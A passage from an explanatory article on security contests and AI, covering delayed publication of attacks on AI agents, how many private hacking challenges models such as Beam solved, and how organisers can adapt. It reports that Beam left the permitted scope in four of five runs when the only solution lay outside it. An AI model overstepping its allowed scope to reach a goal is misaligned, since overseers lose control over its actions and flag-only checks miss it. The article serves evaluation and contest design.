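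Publishing each round's attacks after a delay, perhaps a year, would be a reasonable compromise. AI companies would have time to respond, outsiders could eventually check the results, and new rounds would replace the old attacks. A company testing its own agent can use public attacks as an easy first check and write private ones for the test it relies on.

### When an AI solves the challenge

Another problem with capture-the-flag contests is that a flag proves somebody got in, but not whether a person or a model did the work. Reflection tested Beam and other models on 50 private challenges written by the testing company Irregular, which covered conventional hacking such as web flaws and cryptography. The two strongest models each solved 31. Most models solved all or nearly all of the 14 easy challenges, between half and two-thirds of the medium ones, and one to six of the 14 hard ones.

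Because the challenges were private, the models can't have memorised published solutions. Reflection compared Beam mainly with other open-weight models and used a harness not tuned for security work, so a contestant with a stronger model and a better harness might do well on the hard challenges too. If a contest had only easy challenges, its scoreboard would mostly show who had used an AI.

An AI may also get the flag by breaking the rules. In a separate Gray Swan test, Beam stayed within the permitted scope in all five runs of a challenge it could solve legitimately. When the only solution was outside the scope, it went outside in four of five runs. An organiser who checks only the flag would have counted those four runs as wins. Ten runs is a very small sample.

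Organisers can test their challenges on a current model before deciding how many points each is worth, and give people who use AI a separate ranking. A rule against AI would be hard to enforce online, so a contest meant to measure human skill needs a supervised final. For other contests, organisers can ask for a trace and a short explanation of why the attack worked. An employer can similarly check an applicant's flags by choosing one and asking how the applicant would repair the flaw.
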